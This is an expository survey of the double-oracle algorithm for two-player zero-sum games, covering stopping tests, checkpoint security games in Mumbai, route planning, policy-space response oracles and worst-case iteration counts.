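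The proof also allows other variations, because it only requires every round with a positive gap to add at least one new plan. A program may add only the reply of the player with the larger regret, or several good plans at once. The new plan doesn't have to be a best response. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe first try a fast heuristic and call the exact oracle only if the heuristic fails to find an improvement. But a heuristic reply doesn't guarantee a valid bound. If a heuristic finds a plan that earns 4 against p while the true best response earns 6, then 4 is not a valid upper bound, and a loop that treats it as one may stop too early.

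Removing plans from the pool breaks the convergence proof, because a removed plan can come back and the loop may cycle. Limited memory can still require removal. McMahan's poker strategies took about 7 megabytes each, so he limited each pool to 55 and replaced the least-used ones with their weighted average. To restore the convergence guarantee, he proposed shifting gradually towards fictitious play whenever the gap shrinks too slowly, but he did not use this safeguard in the experiments he reported.

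An iterative solver also needs a rule for adding a new plan partway through the calculation. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) note in *Virtual Double Oracle* that large applications rarely solve their restricted games exactly. The paper uses a solver that keeps a weight for each plan and, after every step, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the plan's payoff. An earlier method reset all the weights to be equal whenever a plan joined the pool, which discarded the solver's progress. The paper's method gives the new plan the weight it would have had if it had been in the pool from the start.

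This takes only one payoff calculation. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, so a plan's total payoff over 1,000 past steps is 1,000 times its payoff against the average of the opponent's mixtures. If two old plans have weights 2 and 1 and the new plan's weight is 3, the new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would give each plan 1/3. In tests on matrix games and small card games, a version that discounts the past could reach substantially smaller gaps than the reset in the same number of steps. A linear program avoids the issue because it solves each restricted game from scratch.

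### When to stop

The two correct stopping tests are whether both replies are already in their pools and whether the gap is at most ε. Adam and colleagues prefer the gap test because it is more general and the gap also measures the quality of the answer.

The tests can disagree when there are ties. Suppose target 3 were worth 3.75 instead of 3. In round 5 the attacker's oracle might then return strike 3, which ties with strikes 1 and 2 but isn't in the pool. The gap is zero, so the pair is already an equilibrium, but a program that checks only the pools would run another round.

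The gap test can fail in the opposite way if ε is smaller than the linear-programming solver's rounding error. Both replies are then already in their pools, but the computed gap stays slightly above ε, so step 7 adds nothing and the loop repeats forever. A program should therefore use both tests, stop when either succeeds, and report the remaining gap.

Checking only one player can stop the loop too early. In rounds 2 and 4 of the hand-worked run, the attacker's best response was already in the pool and U(p) equalled u, so the attacker had nothing to gain. But the value of the game is 3.75, and the defender was conceding 10 and then 6 because the pool lacked plans that the defender's oracle found immediately. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured this error on games with 560 plans per player. Using only the attacker's check, they wrongly accepted solutions at rates of 36.2% and 8.6% for two versions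 of their predicted pools.

Another shortcut is to stop when the restricted value changes by less than some threshold between rounds. The 2026 paper *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* describes this as the more common practice. A game from Zhang and Sandholm's paper shows how badly it can fail. Two players each name a whole number from 0 up to some limit. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers score 0.

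Suppose both pools start with the number 0. In every round, the only equilibrium of the restricted game is for both players to name the largest number in the pools, and the best response is to name the next number up and win 2. The restricted value is therefore 0 in every round, the same as the true value of the game. A program that stops when the value stops changing would stop in round 2 with both players naming 1, although either could win 2 by naming 2. The bounds in that round are −2 and 2, so a program using the gap test would continue.

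The tolerance ε is in the same units as the payoffs. In the four-target game with ε = 0.1, the defender concedes at most 3.85. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe stop when neither player can gain more than 0.001, which allows a gap of up to 0.002.

A tighter tolerance can add little work. When Wang, Liu and colleagues reduced the tolerance from 10% of the payoff scale to 1% in the games with 560 plans, the average number of enlargements rose from 0.07 to 0.48. These runs began with 50 well-chosen plans in each pool, so most needed no enlargement. A run that starts from a single plan could behave quite differently.

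### The robot experiments of 2003

McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on the robot problem from the previous section. Their map showed a hall at Carnegie Mellon University where the team's robots played laser tag, with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles. The team divided the map into square cells between 10 and 50 centimetres wide and let the robot move in 16 directions. A step to a neighbouring cell cost 1. Entering a cell in a sensor's view added a further cost, which fell from 20 next to the sensor to 10 at the edge of its range.

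The opponent chose from a list of sensor placements. One version had 32 placements, combining four locations with eight directions, and the opponent's optimal mixture put 99% of the probability on four of those placements. The robot's oracle was Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The opponent's oracle computed the expected cost of every placement and chose the one with the highest.

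For comparison, the team solved the same game with a single linear program in CPLEX, a commercial solver. This program didn't list the routes either. It had one variable for each cell, standing for the robot's expected cost of getting from there to the goal, and one for the probability of each sensor placement. The times are in seconds:

| Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
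|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 | 10.2 | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not attempted | 39.8 | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 | 15 |

On the 135 × 113 grid with 92 placements, double oracle took 18.3 seconds and the direct program took nearly two and a half hours, 476 times as long. That ratio overstates the advantage of the algorithm itself. The computer was a 1 GHz Pentium III with 512 megabytes of memory, and McMahan and colleagues report that CPLEX ran low on memory in the three slowest cases. In the two cases on the smallest grid, double oracle was about 30 and 12 times faster. The double-oracle times also exclude the overhead of calling CPLEX from the team's Java program. All the results are averages of five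 runs on one map, though the team reports similar results on others. Linear-programming software and hardware have improved since then, so the ratios would be different today.

The number of rounds depends less on the hardware. With 32 placements, the loop took 15, 14 and 15 rounds on grids of 2,430, 15,255 and 60,794 cells. Each round took about 20 times longer on the largest grid than on the smallest, because the shortest-path search had more cells to cover. On the smallest grid, increasing the placements from 32 to 328 raised the number of rounds only from 15 to 47, so the opponent's final pool held at most about one in seven of the 328 placements.

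The thesis gives the tolerance for these runs as 0.005, which is 1/200 of the cost of a single step. Such a small tolerance was practical because both oracles took little computation. One was a shortest-path search, and the other scanned at most 328 placements.

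## Finding best responses in a security game

In the robot experiments, one oracle was a shortest-path search and the other scanned a short list. Neither method works for Jain and colleagues' checkpoint game, where each oracle has to search billions of plans or more. These searches take most of the running time. Jain and colleagues wrote each search as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and called the resulting double-oracle algorithm RUGGED.

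### The defender's oracle

The defender's oracle takes the attacker's mixture q and looks for the placement that loses least against it. Let x(e) be 1 if the placement puts a checkpoint on edge e and 0 if not. Let z(j) be 1 if the placement blocks path j, and let T(j) be the value of the target at the end of path j. The program is:

minimise Σ_j q(j) T(j) (1 − z(j)) subject to

- z(j) ≤ Σ x(e), summed over the edges e on path j, for every path j in the support of q,
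- Σ_e x(e) ≤ k,
- x(e) is 0 or 1 for every edge e,
- 0 ≤ z(j) ≤ 1 for every path j in the support of q.

The objective is the expected loss from the paths that remain open. The first constraint keeps z(j) at 0 unless path j has a checkpoint, and the second limits the number of checkpoints. The program doesn't need to require z(j) to be a whole number. Raising z(j) always lowers the loss, and its upper limit is a whole number, so the solver sets it to 0 or 1.

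Suppose a main road leads to a target worth 10 and has three stretches, a, b and c. Side roads let the attacker join or leave it between stretches. The attacker mixes four paths:

| Path | Stretches of the main road | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.2 |
| 2 | a, b | 0.3 |
| 3 | b, c | 0.3 |
| 4 | c | 0.2 |

With one checkpoint, the best placement is stretch b, which blocks paths 2 and 3 and leaves an expected loss of 4. With two, the best placement is a and c, which together block all four paths. The best pair doesn't include b, so the oracle can't rank the stretches individually and take the top k.

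### The attacker's oracle

The attacker's oracle takes the defender's mixture p and looks for the path with the largest expected gain. Jain and colleagues solve one program per target and keep the best answer. Let y(e) be 1 if the path uses edge e, and let z(i) now be 1 if placement i blocks the path. For a target t worth T(t), the program is:

maximise T(t) Σ_i p(i) (1 − z(i)) subject to

- exactly one chosen edge leaves the source and exactly one enters t,
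- at every other intersection, as many chosen edges enter as leave,
- z(i) ≥ y(e) for every placement i in the support of p and every edge e that it covers,
- y(e) is 0 or 1 for every edge e, and z(i) ≥ 0.

The first two constraints make the chosen edges form a path. They also allow separate closed loops, but a loop can only increase the z(i), so it never raises the attacker's gain and can be deleted. The third constraint forces z(i) to 1 if the path uses an edge that placement i covers. If there are several sources, a single artificial source with an edge to each can replace them.

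A shortest-path search would be much faster, but it needs a fixed weight for each edge, and here an edge's weight depends on the rest of the path. Suppose two roads lead to a bridge, and a target worth 10 lies beyond it. The defender chooses one of three placements, covering road 1 with probability 0.3, both road 2 and the bridge with probability 0.4, and none of the three with probability 0.3. An attacker who takes road 1 and the bridge meets a checkpoint with probability 0.7 and expects to gain 3. An attacker who takes road 2 and the bridge meets one with probability only 0.4, because the same placement covers both, and expects to gain 6. Adding up the coverage of the edges, as the earlier method RANGER did, gives 0.7 for the first route and 0.8 for the second, so a search on these sums wrongly picks road 1.

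### Why both searches are hard

Jain and colleagues prove that finding a best response is NP-hard for both the defender and the attacker. A fast algorithm for either player would also solve a problem that has no known efficient algorithm.

The defender's best-response problem is set cover, which asks whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element of a given list. The proof uses a network with a source, a middle node and a target. Each element has its own road into the middle node and its own road out, and each set of two or more elements becomes a loop at the middle node. The attacker's path for an element enters on that element's road, goes around every loop whose set contains the element, and leaves on the element's other road. A checkpoint on a loop blocks the path of every element in that set, while a checkpoint on an element's own road blocks only that element's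 path. So k checkpoints can block all the paths exactly when k sets cover all the elements. For example, with elements 1, 2 and 3 and sets {1,2} and {1,3}, checkpoints on the two loops block all three paths.

The proof for the attacker uses 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Each clause needs at least one true literal. The proof turns the formula into a chain of stages that the attacker must cross in order. Each clause becomes a stage with three parallel roads, one for each of its literals. Each variable becomes a stage with two parallel roads, one for the variable and one for its negation. If there are n variables, the defender mixes 2n placements with equal probability, one for each literal, and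 each placement covers every road for that literal.

Every route passes through each variable's stage, so it meets at least n of the 2n placements and the attacker fails with probability at least one half. This probability is exactly one half only if the route never uses both a variable and its negation. Making the literals on such a route true satisfies every clause, and any satisfying assignment gives such a route. The attacker's oracle would therefore have to decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

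Best responses are equally hard to find in other network games. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) proves that finding a best response to a mixed strategy is NP-complete for both players in a graph division game. Černý, Ling and colleagues note, however, that in some classes of games best responses are hard to compute but equilibria are easy, and that in others the reverse is true.

### Run times in southern Mumbai

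NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a solver may handle ordinary road maps well. Jain and colleagues tested RUGGED on three maps of southern Mumbai. They placed two to four sources on the edge of each map, as if the attackers came from the sea, and two to four targets inside it. The times are in seconds on a desktop computer with 2 gigabytes of memory:

| Checkpoints | 45 intersections | 129 intersections | 252 intersections |
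|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 6.63 | 17.19 |
| 2 | 6.43 | 32.55 | 626.25 |
| 3 | 22.58 | 486.48 | 2,014.14 |
| 4 | 33.42 | 3,140.23 | 34,344.70 |

The last entry, about nine and a half hours, is the time RUGGED took to solve a game with at least 10^12 attacker paths and about 10^10 defender placements. But going from one checkpoint to four on the largest map multiplied the time by about 2,000, and a police force may have dozens of checkpoints to place. Jain and colleagues wrote that the method needed further work before Mumbai could use it.

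They also timed the three parts of each round. The linear program for the restricted game took considerably less time than either oracle, though they plotted the times without giving the oracles' overall share. In *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games*, Horčík, Torralba and colleagues (2022) found the same imbalance in a game between a park ranger and a poacher. The ranger's oracle, an off-the-shelf planning program, took the vast majority of the computing time. It also slowed as the loop approached equilibrium, because the poacher's mixture spread over more locations and gave the planner a more complicated set of costs.

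Late rounds therefore take a lot of computation, and they may bring little improvement. On a fully connected network with 50 nodes and two checkpoints, Jain and colleagues needed about 210 rounds to bring the gap down to 1% of the highest target value and 310 to reach the exact solution, so a defender willing to accept the 1% gap could skip about a third of the rounds.

### Better responses and the whole of Mumbai

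In their 2013 follow-up, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe define a better response as a plan that beats the current mixture. Their algorithm, SNARES, looks for one with fast heuristics and calls the exact oracle only when the plan they find improves on the current mixture by no more than 0.001.

The defender's heuristic is greedy. For each road, it adds up the attacker's expected gain, q(j) T(j), over all the paths that use the road. It puts a checkpoint on the road with the largest total, removes the paths this blocks, and repeats until it has placed all k checkpoints. In the example with three stretches, it starts with b, which blocks 6 of the expected loss of 10. It then adds a or c, which blocks another 2. This leaves a loss of 2, while the best placement leaves none.

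The greedy method can't do much worse than this. Other checkpoints can only reduce what a new one adds, because they may already block some of the paths through its road. This property is called submodularity. Suppose the best placement of k checkpoints blocks an amount M and the greedy method has blocked g so far. Adding all k roads of the best placement would close the remaining shortfall M − g, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k M, which is less than M/e. The greedy placement therefore blocks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best placement would block.

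The attacker's heuristic is a modified shortest-path search. For each intersection it reaches, it records which placements the path has already met, so it never counts the same placement twice. However, it keeps only one path to each intersection. In the bridge example, the chance of meeting a checkpoint on the way to the bridge is 0.3 by road 1 and 0.4 by road 2, so the search keeps road 1 and returns a route that gains 3, missing the one that gains 6. It computes the correct payoff for the route it returns, but that route may not be the best. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe have no guarantee for the attacker comparable to the 63% guarantee, because the edges of a path can't be chosen independently.

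Each part of SNARES was tested on random networks with 50 nodes, five targets and three checkpoints. RUGGED took 330 seconds on average. Starting from the pools built around the most valuable target cut this to 77 seconds, and starting from random placements raised it to 435. The heuristics without the better starting pools cut it to 4.5 seconds. With both heuristics, the program had to call the attacker's exact oracle in 15.8% of rounds and the defender's in 1.7%.

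On the Mumbai map with 252 intersections and four checkpoints, SNARES took 30.8 seconds instead of nine and a half hours. Part of that difference may come from the computers, since the times for RUGGED are the ones published in 2011. SNARES also solved the road network of the whole city, which has 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. These are the average times in seconds, with three sources:

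| Targets | 1 checkpoint | 5 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 15 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.23 | 1,209.37 | 27.26 | 12.64 |
| 8 | 27.12 | 7,289.03 | 129.51 | 101.09 |

The hardest games are those with five checkpoints. With one checkpoint the defender has few placements to choose from, and with 10 or 15 there may be enough to close almost every route to the valuable targets. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe say earlier work on security games led them to expect this rise and fall. A planner therefore can't assume that a larger force makes the problem harder, or that a test with a small force shows how long the real problem will take to solve.

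### What can justify stopping

SNARES still finds an exact equilibrium because it always calls the exact oracles before it stops. Any double-oracle program can use a heuristic to generate plans, but only an exact oracle, or one with a proven error bound, can justify stopping.

The greedy guarantee can give a lower bound on L(q). Suppose the attacker's mixture would gain 10 if there were no checkpoints, and the greedy placement blocks 4 of this, leaving a loss of 6. No placement can block more than 4/0.632 = 6.33, so L(q) is at least 3.67. The program can use 3.67 as a lower bound but not 6, because a better placement might reduce the loss below 6.

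A mixed-integer solver can also provide a bound if it stops early, because it keeps both the best plan found so far and a limit that no plan can exceed. If the attacker's program stops with a path that gains 4 and a limit of 6.5, the path can go into the pool and 6.5 is a valid upper bound. Černý, Ling and colleagues stopped their oracles after one second and solved games on a map of Lower Manhattan up to about three times faster, with almost the same final pools. They also tried removing unused plans, tightening the integer programs and tuning the solver, but only the time limit helped consistently.

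If the defender can run only one exact oracle, it should usually be the attacker's, which gives the upper bound U(p). Jain, Conitzer and Tambe prove that if the loop uses the exact oracle for the attacker and only the greedy heuristic for the defender, the defender's final mixture concedes at most 0.632 times the value of the game plus 0.368 times what the attacker's final mixture would gain with no checkpoints. In a game with a value of 3.75 and a top target worth 10, that is at most 6.05.

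### Penalties that add up

The attacker's best response in the checkpoint game is hard to compute because a second checkpoint on the same path does the attacker no further harm. If every encounter added to the attacker's loss, the expected loss on a path would be the sum of the expected losses on its edges, whichever placements the checkpoints belonged to. A shortest-path search would then find an exact best response.

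In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025) use a game of this kind to plan supply runs. They developed the model with the US Office of Naval Research. One player, Blue, drives from a start to a destination, while the other, Red, attacks roads and bridges within a budget. Blue minimises its cost, so it takes the defender's place in the notation used here. That cost is the sum of the travel costs of the edges on its route, plus a penalty for each of those edges that Red has attacked.

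Blue's oracle finds the shortest route using the A* algorithm, a faster relative of Dijkstra's. The length of each edge is its travel cost plus the penalty times the probability that Red has attacked it. Red's oracle solves a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each edge is an item whose weight is the cost of attacking it and whose value is the penalty times the probability that Blue uses it. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but a standard method solves it exactly and quickly if the costs or the penalties are small whole numbers.

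Černý, Iyengar and Kroer tested the method on road data from Southern California and eastern Ukraine. The penalty was 1 for an attack on an ordinary road and 3 for an attack on a bridge, and the loop stopped at a gap of 0.1. The Ukrainian map covers supply runs from Kramatorsk to Niu-York and has 5,730 nodes and 18,110 edges. As Red's budget rose from 1 to 6, the number of rounds rose from 19 to 49 and the running time from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds. The largest map had 56,410 nodes, and no game took more than a few minutes.

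They then estimated how often a vehicle would get through if an attack destroyed it with probability 0.5 on a bridge and 0.2 on an ordinary road. On the Ukrainian map, with a Red budget of 6, a vehicle following the mixed strategy got through 71% of the time. A vehicle on the fastest route got through 8% of the time against a Red player who knew the route, and one on a fixed route that took Red into account got through 20% of the time. The roads on the largest map have bottlenecks, so the mixed strategy's success rate there was only 29%, compared with less than 2% for the fastest route.

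The additive penalty makes Blue's oracle easy to compute, but it is a less accurate model of a vehicle that an enemy can destroy only once. The chance of getting through is a product of survival chances, while the game minimises a sum of penalties, so the best strategy on one measure need not be the best on the other. In the Ukrainian tests against a Red budget of 6, Blue got through 80% of the time with the strategy planned for a budget of 5 and 71% of the time with the strategy planned for 6.

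Černý, Ling and colleagues describe the same choice in patrolling. Police can fine a speeding driver repeatedly, so the penalties add up, but they can arrest a drunk driver only once. In the researchers' games, a single linear program of moderate size can find an equilibrium when penalties add up, but finding even a best response is NP-hard when the penalty applies only once.

### Oracles trained by reinforcement learning

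Some games have no convenient formula for the payoffs. A team of guards may follow a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, and simulating the game may be the only way to evaluate it. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) for such games. In PSRO, each pure strategy is a policy, usually a neural network.

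Once the opponent's mixture is fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, and finding a best response becomes a decision problem for one player. Reinforcement learning trains a network on this problem through repeated play, rewarding good results. PSRO adds the trained policy to the pool, estimates its payoffs against the opposing pool by simulation, and solves the restricted game again. Double oracle is the special case of PSRO with two players in which each new policy responds to the opponent's equilibrium mixture in the restricted game.

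This changes which step takes the most computation. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as simulating games to fill in the payoff matrix. With 50 policies in each pool, the matrix has 2,500 entries, so 20 simulations per entry would require 50,000 games.

Recent work applies learned oracles to several kinds of security game. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses them to defend a simulated computer network, where computing an exact best response is intractable, and adds a controller that narrows the defender's choice of actions. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) applies PSRO to a game between an attacker who feeds false data into vehicle routing and a defender who chooses how to detect it.

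A learned policy for choosing a route through a road network has to remember the route so far. Suppose the attacker must pass two forks in a row and can go up or down at each, while the defender covers either both upper roads or both lower roads with equal probability. The attacker should go up twice or down twice, each half the time, and will get through half the time. A policy that chooses each way with probability one half at both forks gets through only a quarter of the time. Černý, Ling and colleagues use this example to show that a policy which looks only at the current intersection can be far from optimal.

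*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests PSRO on a version of the checkpoint game in which an intercepted attacker also loses the value of the target. It compares PSRO with two methods that train both players' mixed strategies directly, without computing best responses. Zhuang and colleagues could calculate the gap exactly in the small and medium games, which had up to 20,029 paths or 22,500 placements. In all of these games, PSRO ended with a substantially larger gap than the other two methods with the same number of simulated games. They attribute this to errors in the learned best responses that build up from round to round.

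The test provides less evidence about double oracle with exact oracles, which it didn't include. The largest network tested has 10,000 nodes, roughly the size of the Mumbai network that SNARES had solved twelve years earlier. The two games differ in their payoffs and limits on path length, so the comparison is rough. Still, a user whose payoffs have a simple formula should try integer programming before training a neural network.

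### Capture the flag

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* combines an exact oracle with a learned one. A team of attackers tries to reach flags on a graph, and the payoff is the expected number of captures. The attackers choose among three fixed movement rules (take the shortest path to a flag, avoid defenders on the way, or plan a few steps ahead), so their oracle only has to compare three numbers.

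The defenders always follow the same movement rule, but a central planner can hide parts of the map from each of them. A defender who can't see one attacker may go after another, or wait at a useful place. A defender plan specifies which parts of the map each defender can see. With two defenders and 200 vertices, there can be as many as 2^400 plans, or about 10^120, so the defender's oracle has to be approximate.

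That oracle is a neural network that removes one vertex at a time from one defender's view until it outputs a stop action. The program rules out removals that would leave a defender with a disconnected map or no flag to protect. The reward is minus the number of captures in a simulated game against an attacker drawn from the current mixture. Early in training, the network also gets a small reward if the defenders end up close to the attackers, since captures alone give it too little to learn from. The program trains a new network from scratch in every round, for up to a million steps.

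On street maps with two attackers and two defenders, the average number of captures over ten random starting positions was:

| Defenders' rule | Vertices | Everything visible | Random views | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest attacker | 100 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol near the flags | 100 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol near the flags | 200 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

The improvement comes from choosing the views well, because random views were no better overall than showing the defenders everything. In a smaller game on a 12-vertex grid, the method reduced captures from 1 to 0. Two of its plans there exploited a flaw in the defenders' rule, which makes a defender stand still if it can't see an attacker. Hiding the attacker at the right moment kept the defender in a good position to intercept.

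The loop stops when the restricted value has almost stopped changing and no new attacker rule has entered the pool. Meeting this condition doesn't prove that the defenders have no better plan, because the learned oracle has no proven bound on its error. In some of the random trials the method found no improvement, and it is unclear whether one existed. But the number of captures can't fall below zero, so if the defenders' mixture holds all three attacker rules to zero captures, it must be optimal, provided that the simulated payoffs are accurate.

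That conclusion covers only the three rules in the attackers' list. On the 200-vertex map, each new attacker rule immediately received more probability than any other when it entered the pool, which suggests that the defenders' plans fitted the rules they had trained against and did poorly against new ones. A real opponent could use a fourth rule, and an exact oracle over those three does not bound what that opponent would gain.

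## How many iterations the loop takes

A double-oracle run takes roughly the number of rounds times the time for two oracle calls. When each call solves a mixed-integer program, the number of rounds largely determines how long a defender waits for a schedule. The proof that the loop ends guarantees only that the number of rounds won't exceed the total number of plans, a very loose limit. Most published runs stop far below it, but some games with very short descriptions nearly reach it, even with exact payoffs and exact oracles.

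### Why most runs are short

The robot experiments and the supply-run games on the Ukrainian map all took fewer than 50 rounds. The checkpoint game on a fully connected network with 50 nodes took about 310, though the defender has 749,700 ways to place two checkpoints. Zhang and Sandholm write that versions of the loop with learned oracles need only tens or hundreds of rounds in much larger games such as Barrage Stratego.

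The usual explanation is that equilibria have small support. Each round adds at most one plan per player, so finding an exact equilibrium in which a player uses 100 plans takes at least about 100 rounds. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports support sizes for 15 payoff matrices from well-known games. A Connect Four matrix with 1,470 plans had an equilibrium that used 23 of them, and in seven matrices a single plan was enough. The largest share was 6 plans out of 56. The matrices hold only a sample of each game's plans (tic-tac-toe has far more than the 880 in its matrix), so the full games may have larger supports.

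Support is also small when one player has few plans. If the equilibrium is unique, both players' mixtures use the same number of plans, so if the defender has 30 possible placements, the attacker needs at most 30 paths, however many the map contains. Supports are larger in games without structure. In a symmetric game with n plans and random payoffs, an equilibrium uses about n/2 plans on average, so the loop would have to find about half of them.

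A small support doesn't guarantee few iterations, however, because the loop may have to add every other plan before it finds the ones in the support.

### Climbing one number at a time

The clearest example is Zhang and Sandholm's bigger-number game, in which the players name numbers from 0 to n − 1 and the larger number wins 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. With four numbers, the attacker's payoffs are:

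| | attacker 0 | attacker 1 | attacker 2 | attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defender 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| defender 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| defender 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| defender 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to name 3, since any other number loses to it. (Zhang and Sandholm write the equilibrium as n, but the numbers stop at n − 1.) If both pools start with 0, the run goes as follows:

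| Round | Both pools | Both players name | Best response | L(q) | U(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus for winning by exactly one causes the climb. Against an opponent who names 0, naming 3 wins only 1, while naming 1 wins 2. The oracle therefore correctly returns 1, but that answer becomes useless in the next round. The gap stays at 4, the full width of the payoff range, until the last round, so a user watching it could not tell whether one round remained or a million.

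With n numbers, the run takes n rounds. A random start helps only a little, because the larger of two random starting numbers averages about 2n/3, which leaves about n/3 numbers to go through.

Solving the restricted game differently would not help either. If m is the largest number used in a mixture over the numbers up to M, then m + 1 beats every number in the mixture and wins the bonus against m. Any higher number does no better against each of them and misses that bonus. The best response is therefore never above M + 1, whichever mixture the loop gives the oracle.

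### A million plans in sixty states

A million rounds is a lot for this game, even though its payoff matrix has a million rows, because Zhang and Sandholm show that the game has a very short description. Suppose n = 2^b, so each number is a string of b binary digits. Both players announce their digits one at a time, starting with the most significant, and neither sees the other's.

The only state the game needs is d, the attacker's number minus the defender's, counting only the digits announced so far. After the next pair of digits, d becomes 2d plus the attacker's digit minus the defender's. If d is 0, the players are level. If d is 1, it stays at 1 only when the attacker announces 0 and the defender announces 1, and otherwise it grows to 2 or 3. Once d is 2 or more, it can never return to 1, so the attacker will win exactly 1 and the game can stop. The same holds with the players swapped.

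Suppose the numbers have two digits, and the attacker names 2 (binary 10) and the defender names 1 (binary 01). After the first digit, d is 1. The attacker then announces 0 and the defender announces 1, so d stays at 1 and the attacker wins 2. If the attacker had named 3 (binary 11), d would have become 2 and the attacker would have won 1.

The game needs about three states for each of the b digits. With b = 20, there are about 60 states and just over a million numbers, and the loop takes about 350,000 rounds on average from a random start. A small road map can also contain many plans, since 20 successive forks allow about a million routes.

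### Which worst cases depend on ties

Zhang and Sandholm construct five families of games on which the loop takes a number of rounds exponential in b. Some of the proofs assume that the program always makes the worst choice when several best responses tie or the restricted game has several equilibria.

| Game | Plans per player in an equilibrium | Starting plans | Ties that must go against the loop | Errors the loop can't reach quickly |
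|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | exponentially many | any | none | only exponentially small ones |
| Bigger number | 1 | random | none | a constant |
| Bigger number, no bonus | 1 | random | best responses | anything below 2 |
| Incrementing (not zero-sum) | 1 | worst case | restricted equilibria | anything below about 1/b |
| Matching pennies with side contests | 2 | worst case | both kinds | anything below 2/b |

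In the game "guess the string", the attacker picks b binary digits and the defender wins only by guessing all of them. Any exact equilibrium uses a number of strings exponential in b, so a method that adds plans one at a time needs exponentially many rounds to find one. An approximate equilibrium takes far fewer. In each round the attacker adds a new string and the defender adds the same one, and after n rounds the error is proportional to 1/n. It reaches 0.01 within a few hundred rounds, whatever b is.

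The strongest result is for the bigger-number game, because both the restricted equilibrium and the best response are unique in every round. An implementation therefore can't reduce the number of iterations by breaking ties differently. The one limitation is that the players can't see the state of the game.

Dropping the bonus removes that concession but creates ties among best responses, because every number above the opponent's now wins 1. The loop therefore climbs slowly only if the oracle always returns the next number up. An oracle that returned the largest winning number would find the equilibrium immediately, and one that chose at random would typically skip about half of the remaining numbers at each step.

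The last game is a small tree that a linear program could solve directly in polynomial time. Chance picks one of b contests. One is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In all the others, the first player always wins by choosing 1. In the worst case, the second player keeps adding plans that differ only in contests already lost, and the gap stays at 2/b for at least 2^(b−1) rounds.

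In this last case, the useless plans don't improve their player's payoff at all, so a program can avoid them by adding a reply only when it gains at least some small α. This rule has no effect on the other four games, where the replies bring real gains. Zhang and Sandholm left open whether the loop can be slow on a zero-sum game in tree form without unlucky ties, and whether such a rule guarantees a polynomial number of rounds on trees.

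### Choosing a different mixture

The standard loop responds to the equilibrium of the restricted game. Other rules respond to, for example, the plain average of the pool or a smoothed version of the equilibrium. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for any rule that uses only payoffs inside the restricted game, and for any N, there is a game with N plans on which the loop either adds all of them or never reaches an equilibrium.

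The construction of the hard game adds one plan at a time. Each new plan is a best response to the mixture that the rule chooses, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every plan already in the game. The last plan beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium on its own, and the loop finds it last. The hard game depends on the rule. Such games can also be constructed with S plans in the equilibrium. A rule designed for one of these particular games would finish in at most S + 2 rounds, but designing it requires knowing the full payoff matrix.

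One practical remedy is to find best responses to K mixtures in each round, namely the restricted equilibrium and K − 1 random ones. For each response, the program computes the lowest regret achievable if that plan joined the pool and the opponent could use any plan in the full game. It adds the candidate with the lowest value, together with the opponent's best reply to the improved pool.

On the hard games built for the proof, the expected number of added plans is at most 2 + 2S/(1 − (1 − c)^(K−1)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the game. With S = 3 and K = 10, the bound is about 9 if c is 0.2 and about 71 if c is 0.01. The guarantee doesn't extend to every game. In the bigger-number game, all K candidates would still be at most one above the highest number in the pool, so this method would also move up through the numbers by at most two per round.

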